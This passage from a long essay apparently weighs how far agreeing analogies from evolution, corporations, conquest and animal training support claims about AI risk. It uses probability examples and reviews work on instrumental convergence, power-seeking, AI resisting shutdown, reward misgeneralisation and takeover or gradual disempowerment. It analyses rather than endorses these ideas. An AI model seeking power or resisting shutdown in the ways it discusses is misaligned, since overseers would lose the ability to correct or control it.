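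That looked like a safe limit, but Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, found exceptions with much more reliable sources. Their numbers could describe a clinic where a patient has a 50 per cent chance of having a disease. Two different signs of the disease each appear in 33 per cent of people who have it and 1 per cent of those who don't. The clinic's laboratory has a 75 per cent chance of being reliable. If it is unreliable, it has a 33 per cent chance of reporting every sign as present, and otherwise reports every sign as absent.

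When the laboratory reports the first sign, the probability of disease rises to 79 per cent. It then reports the second sign, and the probability falls to 67 per cent. Only about 11 per cent of people with the disease have both signs, so the likelier explanation is now that the laboratory reports every sign as present. Asking about the first sign again would have left the probability at 79 per cent.

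The general principle still holds as a rule of thumb, as Claveau and Grenier describe it. In their direct comparisons, testing a second sign is better for most combinations of numbers. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) assumes less extreme versions of both good and bad instruments and finds exceptions in a considerably smaller range of cases.

Claveau's fixed bias fits the AI analogies better than Bovens and Hartmann's coin, since rereading the history of the East India Company won't produce a random new answer. The clinic example is also a fair warning about relying on a single interpreter. Someone who finds the same lesson about AI in biology, business and military history may have noticed a real pattern, or may be like the laboratory that reports every test as positive.

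In *The problem of dependency*, Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025) conclude from cases like these that intuition is not a reliable guide to the value of independence. They also argue that full probabilistic analysis, in its current form, cannot scale to many ordinary real-world problems, even in principle. A small invented example can still show which quantities matter.

### Climate models with common ancestors

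Climate science is one of the few fields where people have measured this kind of dependence. Research centres run their own climate models, but their results are less independent than they look. A full model takes years to write, so most centres start from their previous version, and some borrow parts from one another. *Climate model genealogy* (Knutti, Masson and Gettelman, 2013) found that most models in the then-newest generation were strongly tied to their predecessors, and that some shared ideas and code with other models.

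Pennell and Reichler (2011), in *On the Effective Number of Climate Models*, compared the errors 24 models made in simulating twentieth-century climate. Many of the errors were alike, so they estimated that the 24 models contained as much information as about eight independent ones. The similarity was only partly due to models coming from the same centre, since it extended across the whole group.

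A textbook formula (not the method behind that estimate) shows how a small amount of dependence can have such a large effect. Suppose *n* models have errors of the same typical size, and the correlation between any two models' errors is *ρ*. Averaging them reduces the error as much as averaging this many independent models would:

effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

With a correlation of only 0.1, 24 models are worth about seven, and no number of models is worth more than ten.

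Climate scientists can estimate how much their models' errors overlap because they can compare each model with records of the real climate, region by region. No such record exists for superhuman AI systems, so nobody can measure how often two analogies are wrong about them in the same way. Drawing the analogies from different centuries and continents doesn't remove the need for a record, just as building climate models in different countries doesn't.

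### Four analogies with one shared assumption

In this example, which uses invented numbers, four analogies bear on a conclusion about AI, and all of them apply to AI only if the same assumption is true. That assumption has a 50 per cent chance of being true, whether or not the conclusion is.

- If the assumption holds, each analogy favours the conclusion with probability 0.8 when the conclusion is true and 0.4 when it is false. The analogies are then independent of one another.
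- If the assumption fails, each analogy favours the conclusion with probability 0.8 either way, so it carries no information. The analogies are independent in this case too.

For one analogy, we average over the two possibilities. If the conclusion is true, the analogy favours it with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8. If the conclusion is false, that probability is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.6, or 1.33.

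Somebody who treats four such analogies as conditionally independent will calculate 1.33⁴, which is 3.16. That is a mistake, because the assumption holds for all four or for none of them. The averaging has to come after the analogies have been combined. When the conclusion is true, all four favour it with probability 0.8⁴ = 0.4096. When it is false, they do so with probability

0.5 × 0.4⁴ + 0.5 × 0.8⁴ = 0.2176

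The joint ratio is 0.4096 ÷ 0.2176, or 1.88. If the odds start even, the four analogies raise the probability of the conclusion to 65 per cent, not 76.

The same steps for *n* analogies give

joint ratio = 0.8^*n* ÷ (0.5 × 0.4^*n* + 0.5 × 0.8^*n*) = 2 ÷ (1 + 0.5^*n*)

As *n* grows, 0.5^*n* shrinks towards zero and the ratio approaches 2 but never exceeds it. This is because, even if the conclusion is false, there is a 50 per cent chance that the assumption has failed, and then the analogies agree just as often as they would if the conclusion were true. Agreement is therefore always at least half as probable when the conclusion is false as when it is true. Starting from even odds, a thousand agreeing analogies would raise the probability of the conclusion to 67 per cent, and adding more would make almost no difference.

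The agreement also changes the probability of the shared assumption, and not in the direction a defender would like. If the assumption fails, all four analogies agree with probability 0.4096. If it holds and the conclusion starts at even odds, they agree with probability 0.5 × 0.4096 + 0.5 × 0.0256 = 0.2176. Agreement is therefore more probable if the assumption is false, and the probability of the assumption falls:

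0.5 × 0.2176 ÷ (0.5 × 0.2176 + 0.5 × 0.4096) ≈ 0.35

So, at least with these numbers, agreement among the analogies should make someone less confident that they carry over to AI. The effect is smaller for a person who already believed the conclusion. If they started out 90 per cent confident in it, their probability for the assumption falls only to about 48 per cent.

### When failure guarantees agreement

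In the example so far, an analogy whose assumption has failed still comes out against the conclusion one time in five. A failed assumption might instead make every analogy favour the conclusion, as the street lamp made every white van look blue. To represent this, change 0.8 to 1 in the case where the assumption fails, and leave the other numbers alone. Then

joint ratio = (0.5 × 0.8^*n* + 0.5) ÷ (0.5 × 0.4^*n* + 0.5) = (1 + 0.8^*n*) ÷ (1 + 0.4^*n*)

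This ratio rises to 1.42 with three analogies and then falls to 1.11 with ten, which is lower than with one. Each sound analogy has a one in five chance of pointing the wrong way, so ten of them would all favour even a true conclusion only about 11 per cent of the time. If the assumption failed, all ten would be certain to agree. Perfect agreement among ten is therefore mostly a sign that the assumption has failed, and it lowers the probability that the assumption holds from 50 per cent to about 5.

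A dissenting analogy would actually help here. If three analogies favour the conclusion and one opposes it, the assumption can't have failed, because failure would have made all four agree. The joint ratio is then

(0.8³ × 0.2) ÷ (0.4³ × 0.6) ≈ 2.67

When all four analogies agree, the likelihood ratio is only 1.37. Starting from even odds, the mixed result raises the probability of the conclusion to 73 per cent, and the unanimous result raises it to 58 per cent.

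The opposite change makes agreement much more valuable. If an analogy whose assumption has failed supports the conclusion with probability 0.6, a long run of agreement suggests that the assumption holds. This is because a sound analogy supports a true conclusion more often than that. The same effect appears in Bovens and Hartmann's model, where repeated positive reports are reassuring because a broken instrument rarely gives them. The table gives the joint ratio in all three versions.

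| Analogies that agree | Failed assumption: 0.6 | Failed assumption: 0.8 | Failed assumption: 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.40 | 1.33 | 1.29 |
| Two | 1.92 | 1.60 | 1.41 |
| Three | 2.60 | 1.78 | 1.42 |
| Four | 3.47 | 1.88 | 1.37 |
| Ten | 18.4 | just under 2 | 1.11 |
| Unlimited | no limit | 2 | 1 |

The ceiling of 2 is thus a result of the chosen numbers and not a general law. Let *s* be the probability that the shared assumption holds. If it holds, let *t* be the probability that an analogy favours a true conclusion and *u* the probability that it favours a false one. Let *f* be the probability that it favours the conclusion if the assumption fails. All three columns come from one formula:

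joint ratio = (*s t*^*n* + (1 − *s*) *f*^*n*) ÷ (*s u*^*n* + (1 − *s*) *f*^*n*)

When *t* is larger than *u*, adding more analogies makes the ratio grow without limit if *f* is smaller than *t*. If *f* is larger than *t*, the ratio eventually falls back towards 1. If *f* equals *t*, the ratio approaches a ceiling of 1 ÷ (1 − *s*), which depends only on how probable the shared assumption is, while *t* and *u* determine how quickly the ratio approaches it.

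One analogy gives almost the same ratio in all three columns, so nobody could tell the versions apart by studying just one closely. The versions differ in *f*, how often an analogy would favour the conclusion if the shared assumption were false. People who argue about whether evolution is a good guide to AI hardly ever ask what *f* is for the whole set of analogies.

### Better evidence or more analogies

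In the version with the ceiling of 2, more analogies soon become a poor investment. Going from three to four raises the joint ratio from 1.78 to 1.88. Suppose instead that somebody finds evidence that raises the probability of the shared assumption from 50 to 80 per cent. The joint ratio of the same four analogies becomes

1 ÷ (0.8 × 0.5⁴ + 0.2) = 4

That is twice what an unlimited number of further analogies could achieve without the new evidence. Experiments on AI systems could provide such evidence if they test the assumption directly.

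Another way to improve the result is to find analogies that depend on different assumptions. If two of the four depend on one assumption and two on another, and each assumption independently has a 50 per cent chance of being true, each pair has a joint ratio of 1.6, and multiplying the pairs gives 2.56. If all four depend on separate, independent assumptions, the joint ratio is 1.33⁴, or 3.16, which is the figure that was wrong when all four shared an assumption.

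According to *Derivational Robustness and Independence*, a paper about models, showing that a result survives without one doubtful assumption justifies somewhat more confidence in it, but high confidence requires showing that the result doesn't depend on any false assumption that the models share. Similarly, in the example with four analogies, each additional analogy made the conclusion more probable, but the whole collection can never raise its probability above 67 per cent.

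## Which errors the four analogies share

We can look for errors the four analogies share by taking a claim that several of them rely on to apply to AI and supposing it is false. We then check which analogies no longer support which conclusions.

The choice of conclusion matters because an analogy can stop supporting one claim while still supporting another. If AI systems never get hungry, a dog that steals food is a poor reason to expect theft from AI, but it is still an example of training that worked only while the trainer was watching. The test shows only what support would be lost if the assumption were false, not whether it is false.

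Three shared assumptions seem to matter most:

- Ambition and the pursuit of resources come from being capable and having goals, not only from natural selection.
- Developers' ability to read, edit and rerun an AI system's "mind" won't change the outcome much.
- Advanced AI will consist of unified agents with stable goals.

The table removes them one at a time.

| Source | If ambition comes only from natural selection | If access to the mind makes the difference | If AI has no unified agents with stable goals |
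|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Loses resource-seeking but keeps most of its support for unintended goals. | Loses some support for unintended goals, which developers might notice and correct. | Keeps unintended behaviour, but not unintended goals in the strict sense. |
| Corporations | Loses resource-seeking and much of its support for cheating under supervision. | Loses some support for cheating. Investigators can read a company's records but not its managers' minds. | Loses little, since a company is barely unified itself. |
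| Colonial conquest | Loses resource-seeking. Keeps the point that a small force can win if it tries. | Loses most of its support. Hosts who could read Cortés's plans need not have let him in. | Loses nearly everything, unless people supply the goals. |
| Animal training | Loses the chimpanzee's attack and the dog's reason to steal. | Loses most of its support for bad behaviour after good. | Loses little. A chimpanzee is dangerous without any long-term plan. |

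### Drives from natural selection

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), the neuroscientist Tony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in our ancestors. Intelligence helped violent primates win status and mates, but it is only a means, like horns or sharp claws, and AI systems never had to evolve a survival instinct. In a remark that introduces his essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, the psychologist Steven Pinker similarly blames megalomania on the testosterone-sensitive circuits of one species of primate, not on intelligence.

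Zador and LeCun also point out that female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without a clear dominance hierarchy, while the males fight over mates. This is good evidence because elephants evolved by natural selection too. If intelligence doesn't reliably come with a drive to dominate even in evolved animals, there is less reason to expect that drive in a machine. But a peaceful elephant still wants food, water and safety, and the worry about AI is at least as much about resources as about rank.

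If Cortés's ambition, a manager's wish for a bonus and a chimpanzee's rage have the same evolutionary origin, they amount to roughly one observation about evolved creatures, not three. The evolution analogy's lesson about unintended goals mostly survives, because it would hold equally well if selection had produced peaceful creatures that neglected to have children.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari gave a very short version of the evolutionary argument at Davos in January 2026. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) quotes him as saying that four billion years of evolution show that anything that wants to survive learns to lie and manipulate. Even if that were true, it would apply only to an AI system that wants to survive. Zador and LeCun dispute that AI systems would want to survive, and Harari's support for that step comes from the last four years of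 AI rather than from evolution.

The best reply to them is *instrumental convergence*, the argument that survival and resources help with almost any aim. A robot that has to fetch coffee can't do it if it's switched off, so it has a reason to stay on even if it doesn't fear death.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, expresses this idea mathematically. He considers an agent that always chooses the option with the highest expected value by its own standards. To represent complete ignorance of those standards, he treats them as drawn at random, with no outcome favoured in advance.

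An example shows why power then tends to be useful. An agent can go through one door to outcome A, or through another and then choose between B and C. Each outcome is equally likely to be its favourite, so it takes the second door two times in three. If the second door offers nine outcomes instead of two, the agent takes it nine times in ten.

None of this requires natural selection. But Tarsney also proves that we can't always rank an agent's options by how much power they give it unless we know something about its goals. For example, a system might have to choose between money and information, and which is more useful depends on its goals. He thinks the idea predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

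Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that this reply proves less than people suppose. An agent may not pursue power even when power would help it reach its goals, because it has other goals too. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, since he also cares about fairness and other people. The takeover argument needs the even stronger claim that many AI systems would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

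Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It said that it would not consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. (A chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what a system would do with a real laboratory.)

His distinction is useful for judging the analogies. The abstract argument lacks evidence that agents will pursue power at terrible cost to others. The conquistadors certainly did, but their ruthlessness is also the part of their behavior most likely to come from natural selection, which weakens the analogy.

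Experiments on AI could separate the two explanations. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) points out that researchers can now test the idea on language models that use tools and carry out multi-step tasks. These systems have no evolutionary ancestors, but they learned from human writing, so one that resists being switched off might be imitating people.

A different reply is that AI systems will undergo natural selection. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that AI systems vary, that some do better than others, and that developers copy features of the successful ones. These three conditions are all that a standard definition of natural selection requires. Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich answer in *The Selfish Machine* that domestic dogs meet the same definition, even though how dogs evolve depends on what their breeders want.

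Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one possible case, in which AI systems copy themselves without supervision and compete for computing time and money, much as domestic animals go feral. Evolution would then hardly be an analogy, because the AI systems would themselves be evolving.

Agreement among the sources therefore adds very little support to the claim that capable agents seek resources and influence. People who accept the argument from usefulness don't need the example of Cortés, and people who reject it can attribute his behaviour to his ancestry. This problem affects the claim about unintended goals much less, but evolution was the only source for that claim.

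### Minds that developers can read and edit

Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose argue that AI is easier to control than people are. Parents have to rely on examples, rewards and punishments because nobody can observe and modify everything in a child's brain. Developers can calculate which changes to a neural network would produce the behaviour they want. They can also test the system in many simulated situations and reset its memory each time, so it can't adapt to the tests.

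None of the four sources allows comparable access. The Aztecs couldn't examine Cortés's thoughts, and nobody can rerun his arrival with a different welcome. Companies come closest, because investigators can read their emails and owners can replace their managers. If such access makes AI easier to control, all four analogies make AI look harder to control than it is.

In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes accepts that developers can view and adjust all of a language model's billions of internal numbers. But he argues that it might take decades of work to find a satisfying explanation for why a model reliably answers "apple" rather than "banana". Aircraft designers could probably explain a plane's tendency to pitch left much faster.

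This doesn't quite answer Pope and Belrose, whose argument depends more on being able to edit a model than on being able to explain it. A training algorithm can make "banana" more likely even if nobody knows why the model preferred "apple". But it can correct a mistake only if some measure detects it. In the maze where every door is red, a system that heads for red things gets a perfect score, so training has nothing to correct.

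Something similar has happened in real experiments. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Access to the network hadn't prevented this. However, Thorstad thinks a system trained on nearly all areas of human knowledge is much less likely to make such a mistake.

Byrnes also expects powerful AI to keep learning while it works, as brains do. If reading the morning newspaper changes the system, yesterday's test results may no longer apply. He would find much of the optimistic case plausible for AI trained like current language models, but he also finds some pessimistic accounts of such AI plausible.

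This error most weakens the claim that good behaviour under supervision may not last, which had the most sources supporting it. In most of those sources, the supervisor could watch the other party but not look inside. Those cases are poor guides to a system that developers can freeze, copy and retest, but better guides to one that keeps changing. Volkswagen is still a partial exception, because it shows that access helps only people who have it and use it. Somebody with the code could have read the software that did the cheating, but regulators were testing the exhaust.

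### One agent with stable goals

Thorstad notes in passing that many arguments about power-seeking assume that AI systems have goals and optimise for them, which isn't obvious. Boudry and Friederich explain that although we can describe a chess program as wanting to win, it has no conception of what it is or how it affects the world. Far more capable future systems might still be closer to large collections of habits, helpful under one set of instructions and devious under another, with no aim that persists between them.

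The conquest analogy would then be very weak, because Cortés held on to one ambition through years of setbacks. The corporate analogy would be weakened much less, because it doesn't depend on anyone inside the company holding its aim.

The usual reply is that people will build agents even if agency doesn't arise by itself. Tarsney accepts that language models aren't very agentic on their own. But developers can put one inside a larger system that takes an objective from a user, plans how to achieve it, carries out the plan and adjusts to what happens. Such systems could be worth a lot of money. Byrnes adds that people who badly want to win a war or get rich will be tempted to build an AI that pursues the same goal just as hard.

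People will very likely build agents of some kind. It is less clear whether these agents will have stable goals, because a system that follows its user's instructions may pursue one goal in the morning and another in the afternoon. Tarsney assumes consistent maximisers in his proofs, but he is sceptical of the argument that training will turn every sufficiently optimised system into one.

This also affects the reply to Zador and LeCun. Instead of relying on natural selection, instrumental convergence assumes an agent that has goals and plans how to reach them. Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t* objects that even this compares AI too closely with living things, because a properly designed system's goals are conditional and under outside control. That objection seems misplaced, since the coffee robot's problem isn't biological, but it's fair to doubt that AI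 systems will have the kind of goals the argument needs. Using instrumental convergence to defend the analogies makes them rely more heavily on the assumption that AI systems will be unified agents.

People could also lose control without any such agent. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) contrasts abrupt takeover with a slower process, in which AI replaces more and more human labour and thinking in the economy, culture and government. Voting and consumer choice might gradually lose their influence without any single system planning it. Corporations are a reasonable analogy for this process, but Cortés and the chimpanzee have little to do with it. Dropping the assumption about agents therefore leaves roughly one analogy for a gradual loss of control, rather than four weaker arguments for a takeover.

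### One company, two analogies

Analogies can also share evidence. The East India Company was both a corporation and a coloniser, so citing its conquests under both headings adds no more evidence than citing them once.

The labels make this easy to miss. *What’s the Difference between the AI Threat and the Multinational Mega Corporation?* groups corporations with nation-states as superhuman entities that have enslaved and murdered millions of people, a history that overlaps heavily with colonialism. According to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025), Allison Stanger compares the Company's gradual colonisation of the subcontinent to the growing power of technology firms, particularly AI companies. The colonisers in her comparison are the firms, not their AI systems, so we couldn't infer what an AI system will want even if the parallel were perfect.

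The Company's end should be counted too. After the Indian Rebellion of 1857, the British state disbanded the Company's navy, took over its army and nationalised its possessions in India, according to an article by the historian William Dalrymple that Common Dreams quotes. This is reassuring for people who worry about uncontrollable corporations, because a government shut one down, but for Indians it mostly replaced one foreign ruler with another.

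Citing Volkswagen for corporations and Albuquerque for conquest avoids the double counting, although both cases still consist of ambitious human beings.

Evolution and animal breeding overlap in a different way, because both are forms of selection. Darwin began *On the Origin of Species* with breeding to make it easier for readers to believe that the same process could happen without a breeder. When the two analogies agree, the conclusion is therefore supported only by examples of selection. They disagree about unintended goals, and the obvious explanation is that breeders, unlike natural selection, knew what they wanted and could check whether they were getting it.

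### Errors in opposite directions

AI developers have some foresight, though it's far from perfect, and evolution has none, so the analogy with evolution probably exaggerates the chance of unintended goals. The analogy with corporations probably understates a different risk, that AI will be hard to restrain. O'Reilly's *The Alignment Problem Is Not New* notes that the science-fiction writer Charlie Stross called corporations "slow AIs". A government may have years to respond to a company but only days to respond to an AI system.

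Errors in opposite directions can make agreement more convincing. Suppose the police suspect the owner of a blue van, and they ask his business rival and his brother what colour the van in the accident was. The rival would like him to be guilty. He would say "blue" 95 per cent of the time if it was blue and 70 per cent of the time if it wasn't. The brother wants to protect him, so his figures are only 50 and 10 per cent. If the two haven't talked and both say "blue", the joint likelihood ratio is

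(0.95 × 0.5) ÷ (0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 6.8

Two rivals who both say "blue" would have a ratio of only about 1.8. The brother provides most of the support, because he spoke against his own bias. The police don't need to know which witness is which. As long as the two lean in opposite directions on the same question, one of them must have spoken against his bias.

Unintended goals are a question on which evolution and dog breeding probably lean in opposite directions. Evolution resembles the rival, since a process without foresight was always likely to produce a mismatch. Breeding resembles the brother. Breeders had many generations to work with and animals that never outwitted them, so it was likely to go well even if AI training won't. The two sources don't agree, however. If the rival says "blue" and the brother says "white", the joint ratio is

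(0.95 × 0.5) ÷ (0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 0.75

and the odds that the van was blue fall slightly.

Evolution and corporations are a worse match, because their opposite errors concern different questions. Evolution bears on whether AI systems will have unintended goals, and corporations on whether people could restrain them. Suppose someone uses these sources to estimate a 60 per cent chance of unintended goals and a 50 per cent chance that people then fail to restrain the system, which makes a 30 per cent chance of both. Allowing for developers' foresight and AI's speed might change the two estimates to 40 and 80 per cent, which makes 32 per cent, or equally to 30 and 60 per cent, which makes 18. So we can't tell just from the errors being opposed whether the original 30 per cent was too high or too low.

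Even the direction of a single error can be uncertain. A fast AI system leaves people less time to react, but it also lets developers run far more tests before release. Foresight helps only if developers want something safe, and Boudry and Friederich point out that an army might select AI systems for lethality, much as some breeders select dogs for viciousness. If the police thought each witness equally likely to resemble the rival or the brother, two reports of "blue" would have a joint ratio of about 3.3 instead of 6.8. We would have to know the direction and size of both errors to say that the flaws in the evolution and corporation analogies cancel out, and nobody has measured either.

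## The selective choice of analogies

Analogies can also agree because someone selected them for agreeing, even if their sources are independent and have no flaw in common. Suppose an insurer interviews a dozen passers-by and forwards only the three statements that the van was blue. Those statements agree because of the insurer's selection, even if none of the three witnesses copied from another.

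### The chimpanzee and the golden retriever

Matthew Barnett complained in 2024 that people choose analogies for AI selectively. He listed ten comparisons that people had used to discuss the risks of AI, including an alien species, an engineered virus and the sorcerer's apprentice. His main example was Cotra's comparison of AI to a chimpanzee that grows up in a kind home but may still tear somebody's face off. Barnett saw no strong reason to compare AI to a chimpanzee rather than a golden retriever, which people also raise. He suspected that Cotra passed over the retriever because it would have undermined her point, though he admitted this was hard to know.

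His other example was evolution, which people use to explain how a trained system could end up with the wrong goals. They could also compare training to what a person learns in a lifetime. Pope had already argued that human evolution is a poor match for training an AI system and then releasing it. Lifetime learning is also a less alarming comparison, since most people grow up sharing many of the values around them.

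Barnett accepted that the chimpanzee and evolution analogies show that an AI system *could* turn out badly, but he objected when people used them to suggest that it probably would. In his view, an analogy can explain a new idea, give people a picture, or serve as one example in a class of similar cases. Only the last use can show how often something happens, and he thought it weak unless someone searches for all the relevant examples, whichever conclusion they support, and calculates a rate. He preferred that people mostly drop analogies and argue from detailed facts about AI.

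His own evidence of selective choice is fairly thin. It consists of two pairs of analogies and a list of ten that he called random without explaining how he drew it, so he may have chosen his examples selectively too.

### Choosing by relevance

Several people replied that choosing an analogy isn't bias. Nobody accepts every comparison, and someone who rejects one and keeps another may find the second more relevant. One commenter thought it pointless to ask whether future AI is more like aliens or present language models overall. A physics textbook can compare electromagnetic fields to shaking strings to make one particular point, even though the two have little else in common. Another defended the chimpanzee analogy because it shows that appearances can deceive, which people who think of AI systems as children may overlook.

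This is a good defence of using the chimpanzee analogy to explain a conclusion, but not of using it as evidence. People who choose an analogy because it illustrates their conclusion will choose it whether or not the conclusion is true. Choosing an analogy for its relevance avoids this problem only if they would also have kept it if it had supported the opposite conclusion.

People can also disagree about which analogies are relevant. One commenter argued that the golden retriever was the more selective choice, because people have domesticated only a tiny minority of species. Barnett answered that researchers don't selectively breed chimpanzees, whereas training does select AI systems for good behaviour. Both have a point, because they are counting different classes. Friendly species are rare among all wild species but normal among those that people have bred for generations as companions.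 If we count individual animals instead of species, there are far more pet dogs than pet chimpanzees. Searching the whole class therefore works only after somebody has decided what belongs in it and what to count, and those decisions can determine the answer.

Other readers pointed out that Barnett's own expectations rest on comparisons. He had written that AIs would be "born directly into our society", that people would deliberately shape them, and that they would befriend hundreds of millions of us. One reader thought this sounded like a description of children, and another thought it would fit immigrants. Barnett replied that he had offered the passage as a picture to compare with other people's, not as an argument, and he added a note to clarify this.

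That answers the charge of inconsistency, but he had also called his picture a straightforward extrapolation of current trends. A commenter objected that deciding what counts as "straightforward" also takes informal judgement, much as choosing an analogy does. Present language models, like chimpanzees, are a source for analogies to advanced AI, though surely a much closer one. Another commenter warned that this closeness could itself mislead people into assuming too readily that today's patterns will continue.

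### Four analogies out of twenty

A small invented example shows how much the method of choice matters. Suppose there are 20 candidate analogies for some conclusion about AI, of which 10 favour it and 10 count against it. If somebody draws four at random, the probability that all four favour the conclusion is

(10/20) × (9/19) × (8/18) × (7/17) ≈ 0.043

or about 4 per cent. An advocate who goes looking for four favourable analogies will find them every time. An opponent can just as easily find four unfavourable ones.

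Suppose that 12 of the 20 candidate analogies would favour the conclusion if it were true, and only 8 if it were false. The probability that four drawn at random would all favour it is then 10.2 per cent if it is true and 1.4 per cent if it is false. Their agreement would be substantial evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 7. An advocate would produce four favourable analogies in either case, so the ratio for the advocate's list is 1.

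We usually don't know whether someone has deliberately picked analogies that favour their conclusion. The next table shows how strongly four favourable analogies support the conclusion at different levels of suspicion, assuming that deliberate picking is equally likely whether the conclusion is true or false.

| Chance that the speaker picked the analogies for agreeing | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
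| None | 7.1 |
| 1% | 4.6 |
| 10% | 1.7 |
| 50% | 1.1 |
| Certain | 1 |

Even a 10 per cent suspicion that a speaker picked the analogies to support the conclusion removes most of their value as evidence, because an advocate's analogies always agree, while those sampled honestly rarely all do. If the conclusion starts at even odds, hearing four favourable analogies should also raise that suspicion from 10 per cent to about 66 per cent.

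If a list contains three favourable analogies and one unfavourable one, it must come from somebody who drew at random, because an advocate would have left out the unfavourable one. The list therefore has a ratio of 2.6, however strongly we suspected an advocate beforehand, as long as we weren't certain. In real life, an advocate who knows this might include a token counterexample.

### Selection without an advocate

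A group can produce a selective list of analogies even if none of its members intends to. Barnett's impression was that on forums like LessWrong, where people discuss AI risk, comparing AI to domesticated animals attracted more objections than comparing it to aliens. One commenter thought this was natural because people have limited time and so mostly criticise bad arguments for conclusions they believe are false. The commenter added that overlooking a real catastrophe would be far worse than fearing an imaginary one.

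The difference in consequences may be a good reason for caution, but it doesn't make the surviving analogies better evidence. Suppose the forum starts with the same 10 favourable and 10 unfavourable analogies, and its members persuade each other to stop using 2 of the favourable ones and 8 of the unfavourable ones. A newcomer who picks four of the remaining 10 at random has a one in three chance of getting four that support the conclusion, up from 4 per cent. The newcomer may sincerely report that the analogies agree, without knowing that anybody filtered them. A forum of optimists would remove more of the favourable analogies instead.

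### Counter-analogies as a test

One way to detect selection is to apply people's reasons for rejecting a counter-analogy to the analogies they accept. Cotra, for example, rejected a comparison with Google Maps because programmers decided what it should look like and wrote code to match, whereas developers don't produce modern AI systems that way. That reason is sound, but it affects other comparisons too.

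| Counter-analogy | A reason for rejecting it | What the reason implies for other analogies |
|---|---|---|
| A tool such as Google Maps | People design a tool directly, but AI systems get their behaviour from training. | Nobody trained the conquistadors or the East India Company in this way, so neither can show what aims training produces. |
| A golden retriever | Domestication took a long time and has worked with few species. | Human evolution took far longer, and it produced only one species with our abilities. |
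| Bringing up a child | Children inherit human feelings that make them easier to teach. | Conquistadors and company managers inherited human feelings too. |
| Learning within a lifetime | Our genes are the most fixed thing about us, much as training largely fixes a model before developers make smaller adjustments. | The chimpanzee survives, because its inherited aggression outlasts its upbringing. But dog breeding, which selects genes, becomes a close match to training. |

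The usual analogies may still be right. But someone who applies a reason only to unwelcome comparisons is choosing analogies for the conclusion they support. Choosing them for relevance means accepting the consequences in the last column, which will probably leave a shorter list of analogies that agree less with one another.

One commenter suggested that writers should pair each analogy with a plausible rival and explain which is closer to AI. This takes little effort, but a writer can still choose a weak rival. Barnett thought Google Maps was a weak rival because the better-informed optimists didn't think of AI that way. The forecasting researchers Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong proposed a stricter alternative, in which people list and rate their analogies by a fixed procedure.

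### What a catalogue can show

*Precedents for the Unprecedented*, a 2026 essay, covers thirteen risks. It looks for patterns that have already caused serious harm, so it contains cases that went badly. The section on hired forces that turn on their employers gives ten such cases, from Rome's Praetorian Guard, which once auctioned off the imperial throne, to the Wagner Group's march towards Moscow in 2023.

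These cases do show that hired forces sometimes turn on their employers, and that this isn't limited to one century or one kind of army, which a single case couldn't show. The most useful cases are counterexamples to a proposed safeguard, such as the idea that careful upbringing guarantees loyalty. The Ottoman sultans took boys from Christian families, raised them in barracks and made them personal slaves, so that these soldiers, the Janissaries, would have no other loyalties. The Janissaries still killed one reforming sultan and blocked the reforms of another.

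The catalogue can't show how often hired forces rebel, because it doesn't count those that served without rebelling. Ten betrayals would be a rate of 50 per cent among 20 hired forces and half a per cent among 2,000, but the section would read the same in both cases. A catalogue of betrayals would leave out the Swiss guards, whom popes have employed since 1506 without being overthrown by them. Even the Janissaries served as disciplined infantry for generations before they became a danger to the court.

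The section on drifting values has the same gap. It describes four successions in which the new regime undid a parent's central project, including that of Mary I of England, who restored the Catholicism that her father, Henry VIII, had broken with. Hereditary monarchies have had many successions, and the essay doesn't estimate how many heirs carried on much as before. It concludes that the losers in its cases repeatedly let a more capable force inside their defences, but this pattern is partly a result of how the cases were selected.

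A longer catalogue of analogies strengthens the argument only if the supply of cases is limited. In the example with 20 candidates, an advocate who found nine favourable analogies would have proved the conclusion, because a false conclusion would have had only eight. Recorded history has no such limit, and searching it has become easier. The essay was written with extensive help from an AI system, and a language model could probably assemble a similar catalogue of loyal mercenaries and dutiful heirs in an afternoon.

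### Reference classes with numbers

Freitas-Groff tried something similar in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, a year before Barnett proposed searching the whole class. A *reference class* is a set of past cases that a new case might belong to, and forecasters often use the frequency of an outcome within the set as a starting estimate. Freitas-Groff collected several classes that the arrival of superhuman AI might belong to, and used them to estimate the chance that AI causes human extinction and the share of humanity's present resources that AI would come to control. AI control of these resources wouldn't necessarily be a disaster, since it could in theory increase what humanity can achieve.

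He estimated the chance of extinction by 2070 at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, and AI's share of resources at between 5 and 60 per cent. The table gives his weighted averages over fifty years, with the lowest and highest figures in each class in brackets.

| Reference class | Extinction | Control of resources |
|---|---|---|
| Newly dominant species | 6.7% (0 to 67%) | 6.0% (almost 0 to 50%) |
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids | 0.005% (0 to 0.06%) | No estimate |
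| Governments and companies | No estimate | 20% (5 to 50%) |
| Past inventions | 3.9% (0.6 to 6.3%) | 13.7% (1.3 to 17.8%) |
| AI systems so far | 0.07% (0 to 0.1%) | 30.5% (34 to 69%) |
| Faulty products | 2.3% (almost 0 to 58.5%) | No estimate |

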